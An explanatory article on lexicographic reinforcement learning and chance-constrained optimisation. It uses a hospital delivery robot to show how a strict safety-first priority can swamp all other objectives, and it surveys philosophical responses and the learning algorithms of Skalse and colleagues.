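# Lexicographic reinforcement learning and chance constraints: keeping priorities when outcomes are uncertain

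## Priorities, uncertain outcomes and the example used throughout

Lexicographic reinforcement learning and chance-constrained optimisation are two families of methods for decisions in which one objective should come before the others but no available option is certain to achieve it. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes a learning algorithm for ranked objectives, observes that this first objective is usually safety. Lower-ranked objectives include speed, cost and output. Lexicographic methods rank the objectives, while chance constraints limit the probability that the first one fails. Researchers now describe both in the terms of reinforcement learning.

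### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. The standard model of its situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), and a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. For a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, a state might record which corridor the robot is in, its battery charge and the number of people nearby. The actions might be to wait, turn or move off at some speed. The transition probabilities account for the chance that somebody steps out of a doorway.

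A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Comparing two policies means comparing two streams of rewards spread over time, and the usual way to do that is discounting. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its size, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 three steps away counts for 72.9. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted total:

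V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

Averaging this over the possible starting states gives one score for the whole policy, J(π).

The Q-value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the same total except that the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Suppose moving forward earns an immediate reward of 10 and leads for certain to a state worth 50. With γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, so if waiting has a Q-value of 48, the agent does better to move. Q-values let the agent take the whole future into account by comparing only the actions available now. In a finite MDP with a single reward, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always picks an action with the highest Q-value, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this the fundamental theorem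 of MDPs.

Dynamic programming and reinforcement learning are two ways to find these numbers. Dynamic programming needs the transition probabilities and the reward function, and it updates every state and action in each sweep. Reinforcement learning estimates values from sampled transitions, each consisting of an observed state, action, reward and next state (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*), so it can be used when nobody can specify the probabilities. The agent therefore compares estimates, and Rawat warns that there are no general guarantees of convergence once the problem is too big for a table with one entry per state and action.

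### More than one reward

To use a single reward, somebody must first combine everything that matters into one number. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) starts from cases where this is awkward. For example, the operator of a water reservoir wants electricity, irrigation for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding, and improving one often worsens another. In a multi-objective MDP the reward is therefore a vector, a list with one number for each objective, and so is the value of a policy.

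A single reward puts all policies in order, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. With vectors, one policy is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, in which case it Pareto-dominates the other. When one policy is safer and the other more productive, the vectors alone do not determine which to prefer. Choosing between them requires an additional rule, and there are two classic candidates.

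One way to combine the objectives is a weighted sum, which scores a policy as w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, where Vᵢ is the policy's value on objective i and wᵢ is that objective's weight. The weights determine how much of the second objective makes up for losing one unit of the first. With any positive weights, a large enough gain in the second objective will make up for that loss.

The other candidate is the lexicographic order, named after the dictionary, which sorts words by their first letters and uses the second letters only if the first are the same. A value vector u beats another value vector v if u_k is larger than v_k at the first position k where the two differ. Entries after position k do not affect the comparison. An agent that strictly follows this order first looks for the policies with the highest possible value on objective 1, then looks among those for the highest value on objective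 2, and so on.

To make safety the first objective, Shakerinava and colleagues give an unsafe outcome −1 on that objective and every other outcome 0. If the unsafe event ends the run and the first objective is undiscounted, its expected value is minus the probability of the event, so maximising it minimises the probability of a violation. They illustrate this with a small map on which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one starting state, the left route is safer but the right route gives more reward, and the optimal policy goes left. From another, the two routes are equally safe, and the policy goes right because that route gives more reward. The second case depends on an exact tie, which is easy to arrange on a map where every dangerous state carries the same 0.1 risk.

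### The delivery robot

In this example, the hospital robot's only decision is which of four modes to use for a whole trip, and it chooses before the trip starts. Its first objective is to avoid a collision, and its second is to maximize the value of its deliveries. The figures are invented and represent what the robot would know after perfect learning. Even a parked robot has some chance of a collision, since it may roll or swing its arm into someone walking past.

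| Mode | Collision probability per trip | Delivery value per trip | Value minus 1,000,000 × collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.000001 | 0 | −1 |
| Slow | 0.000002 | 60 | 58 |
| Normal | 0.0001 | 100 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.01 | 110 | −9,890 |

Each mode in the table has more risk and more value than the one above it, so no mode Pareto-dominates another. The robot's choice therefore depends only on how it combines risk and value.

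Under the strict order, the robot picks Park, which has the lowest collision probability of the four modes. No other mode ties with it, so the delivery column does not affect the choice. The robot therefore never delivers anything, which is not what the hospital intended when it put safety first.

The last column shows a weighted sum that subtracts 1,000,000 units of delivery value for each collision. Slow scores highest, at 58. Moving from Park to Slow adds one collision per million trips, which subtracts 1 unit per trip at that weight, but it also adds 60 units of delivery value per trip. Fast scores highest when the weight is below about 1,010 per collision, Normal between about 1,010 and 408,000, Slow between about 408,000 and 60 million, and Park above 60 million.

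A large enough weight therefore reproduces the strict order's choice on this menu, but the match can fail when the menu changes. At a weight of 100 million, the robot parks, as the strict order requires. Suppose a new mode is added with a collision probability of 0.00000101 and a delivery value of 60. Under the strict order, the robot still parks, because Park is very slightly safer. Under the weighted sum, Park scores −100 and the new mode scores −41, so the robot chooses the new mode. A larger weight fixes this case, but an even smaller difference in risk then breaks the match again.

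*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) gives lexicographic ordering as an example of a preference that no scalar (a single number) can represent. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a sharper result, that a single reward function of the ordinary step-by-step kind can express a ranking of policies by several rewards if and only if that ranking is a linear weighting of them. The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, but an agent needs only the best one. Shakerinava and colleagues grant that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for this in a known and fixed environment. For the robot's four modes, any weight above 60 million makes Park the top choice.

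In utility theory, a strict priority differs from a large penalty in one axiom, Continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of a single number if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Continuity is the one requiring that whenever p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Let p be a delivery worth 100 with no collision, q an idle trip with no collision, and r a collision. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000,000, the gamble is as good as the idle trip when the chance of a collision is about one in 10,000. Under the strict order no such gamble exists, because any chance of a collision makes the gamble worse than the idle trip, and no chance at all makes it better. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms but not Continuity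 can still be represented numerically, by a vector of utilities compared in lexicographic order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends his theorem to MDPs. A strict priority is therefore a coherent preference, and any objection to it has to rest on the choices it leads to.

Weighted sums also have problems, mostly with who picks the weights and how. In the usual routine, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent, looks at what it does, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the behaviour looks acceptable. They call this semi-blind because the engineer sees only the few weightings that were tried. Changes in behaviour can also be far from proportional to changes in the weights. For the delivery robot, raising the collision penalty from 2,000 to 200,000 changes nothing, while raising it from 400,000 to 410,000 cuts the collision probability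 by a factor of fifty. Hayes and colleagues also object that the engineer ends up deciding a trade-off that belongs to somebody else, here the hospital. *LPPG-RL* adds that practitioners who want a weighted sum to respect a ranking must set extreme weights by hand, with no guarantee that the higher-priority objective holds.

This does not make the strict order the better default. Shakerinava and colleagues limit it to settings where the objectives cannot be traded off, and say that such settings may be less common in practice. Most hospitals would accept one more collision in a million trips in exchange for having their medicines delivered. They would want a rule that lets the robot leave its parking space without treating every collision as something to trade against deliveries.

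### Two ways of loosening the order

The first device, slack, keeps every option whose value on the first objective is within a set distance of the best attainable value. The second, a chance constraint, keeps every option whose probability of violation is at most a fixed level δ, regardless of how safe the best available option is.

Both methods then use the lower objective to choose among the remaining options, but they set the cut-off from different reference points. If engineers made Park ten times safer, the cut-off under slack would move with it, while the cut-off under a chance constraint would stay the same.

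*Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares a cap on risk with the penalty method (a weighted sum) and the strict order. In its test problem, an agent must reach a target, and the direct path runs through an unsafe region. Risk is the portion of the path that lies inside the region. The strict order takes the longer path around the region, the penalty method cuts through part of it to save distance, and the cap can produce either path, depending on δ. The problem somewhat favors the strict order because the agent can reach the target without any risk, whereas the delivery robot has no mode that completes the delivery without risk.

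### Where the two approaches come from

Work on chance constraints began almost forty years before work on lexicographic reinforcement learning, and in a different field. Charnes and Cooper (1959) wrote *Chance-Constrained Programming* for managers and planners. They wanted decision rules for planning over time under uncertainty, and they showed their method on a typical industrial problem. Their later paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963), says the method "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits". It also gives conditions under which a planner can replace the random problem with one that contains no random elements.

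Researchers have since applied the idea to reinforcement learning. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies agents that do not know the transition probabilities. Each step of a run has a safety cost, and the discounted total must stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. Because this condition applies to the whole run, the policy may need to track more than the current state.

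Multi-criteria reinforcement learning dates from *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), who took the idea of ranked criteria from earlier work by Mitten and Sobel on sequential decisions. They cite Asimov's laws of robotics as an example of ranked criteria and accept the weighted sum as a reasonable alternative. Later authors generalised their method. Shakerinava and colleagues credit Wray and co-workers (2015) with an algorithm that allows each objective some slack. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) built a family of learning algorithms with a tolerance parameter and identified the 1998 algorithm as the case in which the tolerance is zero. Strict ranking is still used. One of the agents in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first minimises expected violations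 of its norms, then a second kind of non-compliance, and considers ordinary reward last.

The main example in the 1998 paper is an ass standing between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, and since it cannot bear to lose either, it stays put and starves. Gábor and colleagues rank eating above guarding the plates, but they count food, the first criterion, only up to the amount the ass needs to stay alive. Every policy that keeps the ass alive then gets the same score on that criterion, so the number of stolen plates can decide between them. The researchers use this cut-off because lower criteria are useful only if the main criterion has more than one optimal solution.

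## How a tiny risk to the first objective can decide every choice

The exact ties that bring a lexicographic agent's second criterion into play are rare when the first criterion is the probability of an accident.

### What swamping is

The first utility, u₁, is the safety score described earlier, which is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An option a with violation probability p(a) therefore has an expected u₁ of −p(a). The second utility, u₂, measures everything else, such as the value of deliveries.

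A lexicographic agent therefore prefers a to b whenever p(a) is smaller than p(b), whatever the two options offer on u₂. It compares expected u₂ only if p(a) and p(b) are exactly equal.

Swamping occurs when the first objective decides every choice because options almost never tie exactly on it. The second objective can affect the choice from a menu only if at least two options share the lowest probability of violation and differ in expected u₂. For the delivery robot, only Park has the lowest probability, so the robot would still park if the value of a slow trip rose from 60 to 60 billion.

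The size of the difference in risk does not matter either. The extra mode considered earlier, with a collision probability of 0.00000101, would cause one more collision than Park per 100 million trips, on average. A hospital that sent out 100 trips a day would see that additional collision about once every 2,700 years, but the strict order still rules out the mode. If engineers made the whole robot safer by dividing all four collision probabilities by a million, the strict order would still select Park, because its probability would still be the lowest. Under a weighted sum with a penalty of 1,000,000, the same improvement would change the choice from Slow to Fast.

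Ties are rare because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and almost every feature of an option changes it slightly. Suppose the robot had a speed dial instead of four modes, and the risk of collision rose even slightly with speed. Only one setting, standing still, would then have the lowest risk.

### Huemer's three answers

Moral philosophers met the same difficulty in theories that put some duties above any amount of benefit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, starts from the premise that no amount of the lesser good can justify an action the agent knows would violate the higher duty. He then gives the agent a choice between an action that would certainly produce a great deal of the lesser good but has a probability p of violating the duty, and an alternative that would certainly do neither. The premise covers only the case where p is 1, so the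 theory needs a further rule for smaller values, and Huemer considers three.

Zero risk tolerance forbids the risky option whenever p is above 0. Huemer objects that nearly every contingent proposition has a nonzero probability on anyone's evidence. A person might have forgotten a promise she made, so anything she does has some chance of breaking one. If she may never risk breaking a promise, every action open to her is wrong. Similarly, a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any improvement in lives that are barely worth living would have to spend everything on training artists, since almost anybody has some chance of producing a masterpiece.

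Maximal risk tolerance forbids the risky option only when p equals 1. Almost nothing is certain in advance, so this prohibition would almost never apply. A court that must never knowingly punish the innocent could convict a defendant who was 99% likely to be innocent if enough good came of it.

Huemer's remaining rule sets a threshold between 0 and 1. He objects, as Jackson and Smith did in 2006, that two actions can each meet the threshold while the pair fails it. He concludes that the lexical ranking should be abandoned. If a violation that is certain counts against an action with some finite weight W, a violation with probability p should count with weight p × W. This is the weighted sum again, with W as the penalty.

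The three rules cover every case as long as a higher risk never makes a forbidden action permissible. Huemer's example includes an option with no risk, but the delivery robot has no such option. Zero tolerance could therefore forbid all four of the robot's modes, as it forbids every action in the promise case, or it could require the least risky one. A lexicographic agent chooses the least risky option, so it always has a permitted action, but the first objective alone determines which action that is.

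*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) defends lexical priorities and names three problems they face under risk. Its running example is an official who could raise the speed limit for driverless cars, which would please passengers but might kill pedestrians.

- The Permissiveness Problem arises if a death has infinite disvalue. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so raising the limit and keeping it both have an expected value of minus infinity. The theory then permits either, even if one is far more dangerous.
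- The Low Risk Problem arises when a negligible probability of violation is enough to rule out an acceptable option. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, calls it the problem of risk.
- The Agglomeration Problem arises when a theory gives one verdict on several considerations taken separately and a different one on the same considerations taken together.

Lee-Stronach solves the Permissiveness Problem with finite, multidimensional utilities, which the official compares in lexicographic order. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the public will be careless. If carelessness would lose 1,000 units of safety under a higher limit and 2 under the present one, the expected losses are 50 and 0.1, so the official should keep the present limit. With infinite values, the official could not have told these losses apart. But the Low Risk Problem remains, because any difference between the two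 expected losses, however small, still decides the choice before passengers' satisfaction is considered.

### What follows from dropping Continuity

In utility theory, swamping becomes possible once an agent gives up Continuity, the axiom that a small enough chance of disaster is worth accepting for an ordinary gain. Shakerinava and colleagues replace it with an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, for any two gambles p and q with only safe outcomes, the agent prefers q to a gamble that gives a critically unsafe outcome with probability ε and p otherwise, for every ε above 0. Continuity still applies among the safe gambles.

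Safety First compares a risky gamble with a perfectly safe one, as in Huemer's example. Extending the ranking to menus where every option is risky requires a second axiom, Independence, which lets an agent cancel whatever two gambles have in common. Park and Slow share a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Cancelling it leaves a choice between an idle trip that is certain to be safe and a slow trip that still has about a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. By Safety First, the idle trip is better, however valuable the delivery. Shakerinava and colleagues prove a general lemma that the gamble with the higher probability of safety is better, and that the safe parts matter only if those probabilities are equal. Anyone who accepts both axioms is therefore committed to swamping even when no option is risk-free.

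The utilities of −1 and 0 follow from these axioms, so a designer does not have to assume them. For decisions in sequence, the researchers add Memorylessness, under which past events do not change preferences over what comes next unless they have already settled the outcome. Consider a step e that does not end the run, followed by a future τ. Its two utilities are

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ),

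where r(e) is the reward for the step and γ(e) is the multiplier on later utility. Since u₁(τ) is minus the probability of a violation, 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. A reward of 60 now, followed by a future with a 0.1 chance of disaster, therefore adds 0.9 × 60 = 54. A disaster cancels the reward that the agent has already collected.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that every finite MDP with lexicographic rewards, like an ordinary finite MDP, has a policy that assigns one action to each state and is optimal from every starting state. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 for every objective. The first objective in the equations above has a factor of exactly 1, so the theorem as stated does not cover the safety case. A designer could make it apply by discounting violations too, but then a collision tomorrow would count for less than a collision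 today.

### The precautionary principle

The lexical utility model applies the same pair of utilities to public policy, as a way to formalise the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration's version of the principle, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics had argued that no version of the principle could be a coherent decision rule. Bartha and DesRoches answered them in 2021 with a rule built on lexicographic expected utility, which Steel and Bartha developed in 2023. A harm threshold separates catastrophes, which count towards the first utility, from ordinary costs and benefits, which count towards the second. A policy with a lower probability of catastrophe therefore always ranks above one with a higher probability. When several equally bad catastrophes could occur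 together, Steel and Bartha minimise their expected number.

Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, tests the model on a government deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic. Suppose the model counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. All the health advisers expect at most 999 if the country stays open, and the government judges that the economic gain justifies staying open. Then a fringe expert, the one everybody trusts least, predicts 1,000. Because he might be right, no economic gain could now justify staying open under the lexical model. Stefánsson finds this implausibly extreme, since one patient more or less makes a trivial difference from society's point of view.

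Making the harm threshold vague removes the sudden jump but allows a cycle. Suppose that one additional patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. The government can then face a long series of policies, each adding one more patient and enough money to make up for it, so that each policy beats the one before. The last policy clearly leads to catastrophe, so the first beats the last, and the preferences form a cycle. The model could avoid the cycle by permitting neither of two neighbouring policies where the threshold is unclear, but a government with only those two options would then have no permitted choice. The trilemma consists of the extreme jump, the cycle and this paralysis.

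Stefánsson's second version depends only on probability. Before the Large Hadron Collider's test run in 2008, critics including the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN, which runs the collider, found no danger in its safety review. Stefánsson thinks the critics were almost certainly wrong, but that their arguments should still have raised the probability of disaster by a tiny amount. Under the lexical model, any such increase would have been enough to cancel the experiment, whatever its benefits. A rule that ignored very small probabilities could have allowed the experiment, but one more professor's dissent could then have raised the estimate just above the cut-off and cancelled it.

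Bartha and DesRoches acknowledge that their model can have counterintuitive absolutist implications. They defend it partly on practical grounds, because people must make some high-stakes decisions when the probabilities and utilities are too indefinite for ordinary expected utility theory. Stefánsson grants that the model may do better than cost-benefit analysis in such cases. But this defence fits poorly with a rule that lets a difference of one in a billion decide the choice, since people who cannot estimate the probabilities well often cannot tell which policy has the lowest risk. The defence works better if people sort risks into a few coarse grades, such as negligible, moderate and high. Many policies would then tie on the first utility, and ordinary costs and benefits would count again.

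### Ignoring negligible risks

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) responds to the Low Risk Problem by keeping the lexicographic order but having the agent first drop every state whose odds relative to the most probable alternative fall below a set ratio, such as 1 to 99. The agent then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and maximises expected utility in lexicographic order.

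In the thesis's example, raising the speed limit has a 0.001 chance of meeting a careless public, with a loss of 1,000 units of safety. Keeping the limit has a 0.45 chance of losing 2 units. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so under the strict order the official keeps the limit. If the official ignores the 0.001 chance, the expected losses become 0 and 0.9, and the official raises the limit.

Applied to the delivery robot, the method gives different choices for different ratios.

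| Odds below which the robot ignores a collision | Modes that count as collision-free | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million | None | Park |
| 1 to 100,000 | Park, Slow | Slow |
| 1 to 1,000 | Park, Slow, Normal | Normal |

With the middle ratio, the robot leaves its parking space and still treats the collision risks of Normal and Fast as overriding. Swamping disappears only because two modes fall below the cut-off and tie at zero. With the strictest ratio, no mode falls below it, and the robot parks as before. The choice between Slow and Normal depends on the ratio, much as it depended on the penalty in the weighted sum.

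Lee-Stronach lets the ratio vary between decisions. The right ratio is the one that would maximise expected moral value if the agent followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the information, the time available and the agent's skill at weighing evidence. This gives a busy official a good reason not to investigate every conspiracy theory. The reason is weaker in the speed-limit example, because the official already has both figures. If she ignores the small chance, she chooses an expected loss of 1 over an expected loss of 0.9, which is worse on the objective that is supposed to come first.

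Smith gives a reason why even an ideal reasoner, with no limits on time or skill, might do well to ignore tiny risks. His example is a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If the driver treats a fatal accident as a live possibility, the trip becomes a matter of life and death, and the value of relieving the headache drops out of consideration. In Smith's framework, the driver may ignore such a risk but does not have to.

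A probability cut-off can give different verdicts depending on how finely outcomes are described. Smith illustrates this with a pile of 10 million identical pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The agent ignores any outcome less likely than one in 5 million. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million, so the agent must consider it and must not hand over a pill. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, so the agent may ignore all ten and hand over a pill. If the agent also lists the harmless pills separately, every outcome falls below the cut-off and the agent has none left to consider. Lee-Stronach's odds-based ratio prevents this last result because it always keeps the most probable outcome, but Smith proves that finer descriptions can still change the verdict.

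The robot has the same weakness. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, it takes into account Normal's collision risk of one in 10,000. But if a programmer divides the trip into 100 equal stretches of corridor and lists a collision in each as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of one in a million, and the robot ignores it. The robot then switches from Slow to Normal, although the actual risk of a collision is the same as before.

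### Abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones

Smith's remedy is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, a measure he calls normic risk. An outcome is more abnormal the more explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive, with a sober driver and a sound car, would need an explanation, such as the driver losing consciousness or somebody tampering with the brakes. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would need no special explanation.

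Smith assigns the most normal outcomes an abnormality of degree 0, the next most normal degree 1, and so on. An outcome that can come about in several ways is only as abnormal as the most normal of them. If an outcome is divided into parts, at least one part is therefore as normal as the whole, even though each part is less probable. The agent ignores outcomes above a chosen degree and weighs the rest by their ordinary probabilities. Smith proves that, for any decision, describing the outcomes in more detail eventually stops changing the result.

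On this account the driver may go to the pharmacy but may not hand over a pill from the pile, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Smith accepts that verdict. Swamping therefore remains wherever an ordinary random process produces the risk, since no number of headaches could justify taking the one-in-a-billion chance. The delivery robot may also face swamping. If it rolls into someone while parked, a brake has probably failed, which needs explaining. A person stepping out of a doorway in front of a moving robot may need much less explanation. If the designers ignore only the brake failure, Park counts as collision-free and Slow does not, so the robot parks.

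Conversely, an outcome can be probable and still highly abnormal, so an agent that followed Smith's rule could ignore something likely to happen. Smith calls this troubling. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high and leaves a full treatment for later work.

### Exact ties and exact zeros

Swamping does not arise when several options tie exactly for the lowest risk but differ in their other value. Such ties can occur when the options differ only in ways that do not affect the hazard. For example, if the robot can carry either of two loads along the same corridor at the same speed, and the loads do not affect how it handles, its collision risk is the same with either load, so it chooses by delivery value.

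Options also tie when each has a risk of exactly zero. In an MDP, this happens in any state from which no violation can be reached. If the model puts the robot in a locked charging room with nobody inside, every action there scores 0 on the first objective, and the second objective determines when to charge and when to update the software. The risk is zero only in the model, since a cleaner with a key could still walk in.

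A designer can make more options score exactly 0 on the first objective by defining it in terms of something the agent fully controls. Suppose the objective only forbids the robot to select a speed above one metre per second. Every mode within the limit then scores exactly 0, and the robot can choose the most productive of them. However, collisions below that speed no longer count as violations.

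Huemer examines a moral version of this approach, the doctrine of double effect. In its absolute form, the doctrine forbids intentionally harming the innocent but sometimes allows harm that is foreseen and not intended. A military pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, yet he may seem to know for certain that he does not intend them to, so even zero tolerance would leave him some permitted actions. One objection is that people can be wrong about their own intentions, which Huemer thinks the doctrine could handle by counting only conscious ones. He takes more seriously the objection that someone may intend to harm a particular person who has a probability p of being innocent. The doctrine then needs a rule for which values of p permit the harm. A rule that forbids the robot to drive into any person it has detected has the same problem, because the robot's camera gives only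 a probability that the shape ahead is a person.

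## Learning in strict order of priority

An agent that learns from experience will almost never see an exact tie, even where one exists, because it has only estimates of the Q-values. For example, the delivery robot's two equally risky loads might each have a true collision probability of 0.000002. After a great many trips, sampling noise might still leave the robot with estimates of 0.0000019 for the first load and 0.0000021 for the second. If it kept only the option with the lowest estimate, it would always carry the first load, even if the second were worth ten times as much.

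Skalse and colleagues deal with this by adding a small tolerance, τ, to the comparison. They use it in two kinds of algorithm, one that filters actions by their Q-values and one that adjusts the policy directly.

### Filtering the actions

The value-based algorithm keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective i. In each state, it chooses an action as follows.

1. With a small probability, it picks any action at random in order to explore. This probability falls towards zero, but slowly enough that exploration never stops altogether.
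2. Otherwise, it finds the highest Q₁ among all the actions and discards every action whose Q₁ is more than τ below it.
3. Among the remaining actions, it finds the highest Q₂ and discards every action more than τ below that. It then does the same for each later objective.
4. It picks at random from whatever is left.

For the robot, Q₁ is minus the estimated collision probability. With τ = 0.0000005, both loads pass the first filter because their estimates differ by only 0.0000002, and the robot then chooses between them by delivery value. The estimates for Park and Slow differ by 0.000001, which is more than τ, so the robot still discards Slow.

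After acting, the agent observes a reward rᵢ for each objective and a next state s′. It moves each estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ],

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. In ordinary Q-learning, the maximum covers every action available in s′. In the lexicographic version, it covers only the actions in s′ that pass the filters for all the objectives above i.

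To see why, suppose a step earns the robot 5 units of delivery value and takes it to a junction. From there, a crowded corridor offers another 100 units with a 0.1 chance of a collision, and an empty one offers 10 units with no risk of one. The robot will take the empty corridor. With γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning on the second objective would set a target of 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95 for the step, drawing the robot towards the junction for a reward it will never collect. The restricted maximum gives a target of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is the discounted value the robot will actually get.

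### What the convergence theorem requires

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. Four are familiar from ordinary Q-learning. The states and actions must be finite, the rewards must be bounded, and either the discount factors must be below 1 or every run must eventually end. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, which requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The robot would therefore have to keep trying Fast, which causes a collision once in every 100 trips. The researchers acknowledge that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training.

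The remaining condition limits the tolerance:

0 < τ < min |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a′)|.

The minimum covers every objective, every state and every pair of different actions, and qᵢ is the true Q-value. Taken literally, this excludes ties, because if two actions tie anywhere, the smallest gap is 0 and no positive τ can be below it. The theorem would then cover only problems in which the first objective picks the action in every state and the others never matter. The researchers probably meant the smallest gap between values that differ, since their proof relies on the filter eventually keeping exactly the actions that tie, and their discussion of tolerances includes a case where two actions tie.

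On that more generous reading, the tolerance τ is smaller than every real difference in value. The agent can then recognise ties despite noise, but it can never give up any safety. For the robot's four modes, τ must be below 0.000001, the gap between Park and Slow. Only Park then passes the first filter, so the robot learns to stay parked. Wherever the true risks differ, an agent that converges to the strict order lets safety swamp its other objectives.

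Learning such a small difference also takes a lot of experience. If the robot estimated its risks by counting collisions, it would need about 12 million trips in each mode before the gap between Park and Slow reached two standard errors. At 100 trips a day, that is about 330 years per mode. In practice, the robot would have to learn in a simulator accurate enough to capture differences of one in a million.

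Skalse and colleagues call their condition on τ "quite strong" because the gaps generally can't be worked out in advance. They also prove that a larger τ reduces long-run performance on the first objective by at most τ/(1 − γ), but a tolerance that large does more than detect ties, because it also gives the agent slack to choose actions that are worse on the first objective.

### Adjusting the policy directly

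The policy-based algorithm is for agents whose policy is a neural network with parameters θ. Instead of filtering actions, it puts a constraint on the policy as a whole. Let K₁(θ) and K₂(θ) measure how well the policy does on the first two objectives. The agent first maximises K₁ and records the level it reaches, k₁. It then solves

maximise K₂(θ) subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ.

A third objective would come with two such constraints, one for each objective above it.

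The agent enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ₁, which is the weight on the first objective. It adjusts θ to increase K₂ + λ₁K₁. It raises λ₁ when K₁ is below k₁ − τ and lowers it, though never below zero, when K₁ is above that level. At the solution, λ₁ equals the gain in the second objective from loosening the constraint by one unit. For the robot, λ₁ has to reach 60 million per collision, the weight above which the weighted sum chose Park.

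At any moment, the algorithm follows a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, and it adjusts the weights as it learns. The designer doesn't have to guess the weights, but they still have to become very large when the risks are close. For the extra mode that is only 0.00000001 riskier than Park, the multiplier would have to reach 6 billion.

The agent could solve these problems one after another, but Skalse and colleagues found it more efficient to solve them together at different learning rates. With two objectives, the value estimates change fastest, followed by the policy's steps on the first objective, its steps on the second, and then the multiplier. The ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one goes to zero, so each process runs as if the faster ones had already finished.

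The Lagrange method in this algorithm needs at least one policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and a positive tolerance τ provides it. The tolerance shrinks to zero during learning, so the constraint ends up strict.

The learned policy may follow the priority order only approximately. The convergence theorem allows an error that depends on how well the networks can represent policies and values, and some versions guarantee only a local optimum, the best among similar policies. For the robot, an error of 0.00001 in the collision probability would be ten times the gap between Park and Slow. A network with that error might let the robot drive, but only because its estimates were too inaccurate to distinguish the two modes.

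### Experiments in three environments

Skalse and colleagues tested one value-based learner, LDQN, and two policy-based learners, LA2C and LPPO, on tasks where the agent should minimise a cost first and maximise a reward second. They compared these learners with three earlier algorithms for learning under constraints. RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a set level. They ran each algorithm ten times in each environment.

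The researchers had to set a cost limit for each of the earlier algorithms. In GridNav, for example, RCPO had to keep the expected cost at or below 5, and VaR_AC had to keep the cost under 5 with a probability of at least 0.95. The lexicographic learners needed no such limit, which the researchers see as an advantage when nobody knows how much safety an environment allows. LDQN needed a tolerance, though, which the researchers set at 0.1% of the best Q-value in CartSafe and 5% in the other two environments.

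| Environment | Cost (first objective) | Reward (second objective) | Lexicographic learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Moving a cart outside a safe region | Keeping a pole high | Quite safe, with LDQN earning the most reward |
| GridNav | Entering unsafe squares | Reaching a goal quickly | LDQN safest but with no reward; LA2C and LPPO earned the most |
| Intersection | 1 per collision | 10 for reaching the destination | No safer than a random agent, but reward improved |

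In CartSafe, policies can earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region. Many policies therefore tie at a cost of exactly zero, and the second objective can break the tie, so the environment does not test for swamping. LDQN earned about as much as learners that ignored the cost, but it sometimes left the safe region, so it had not learned the strict order exactly. LA2C and LPPO kept the cost lower but earned less.

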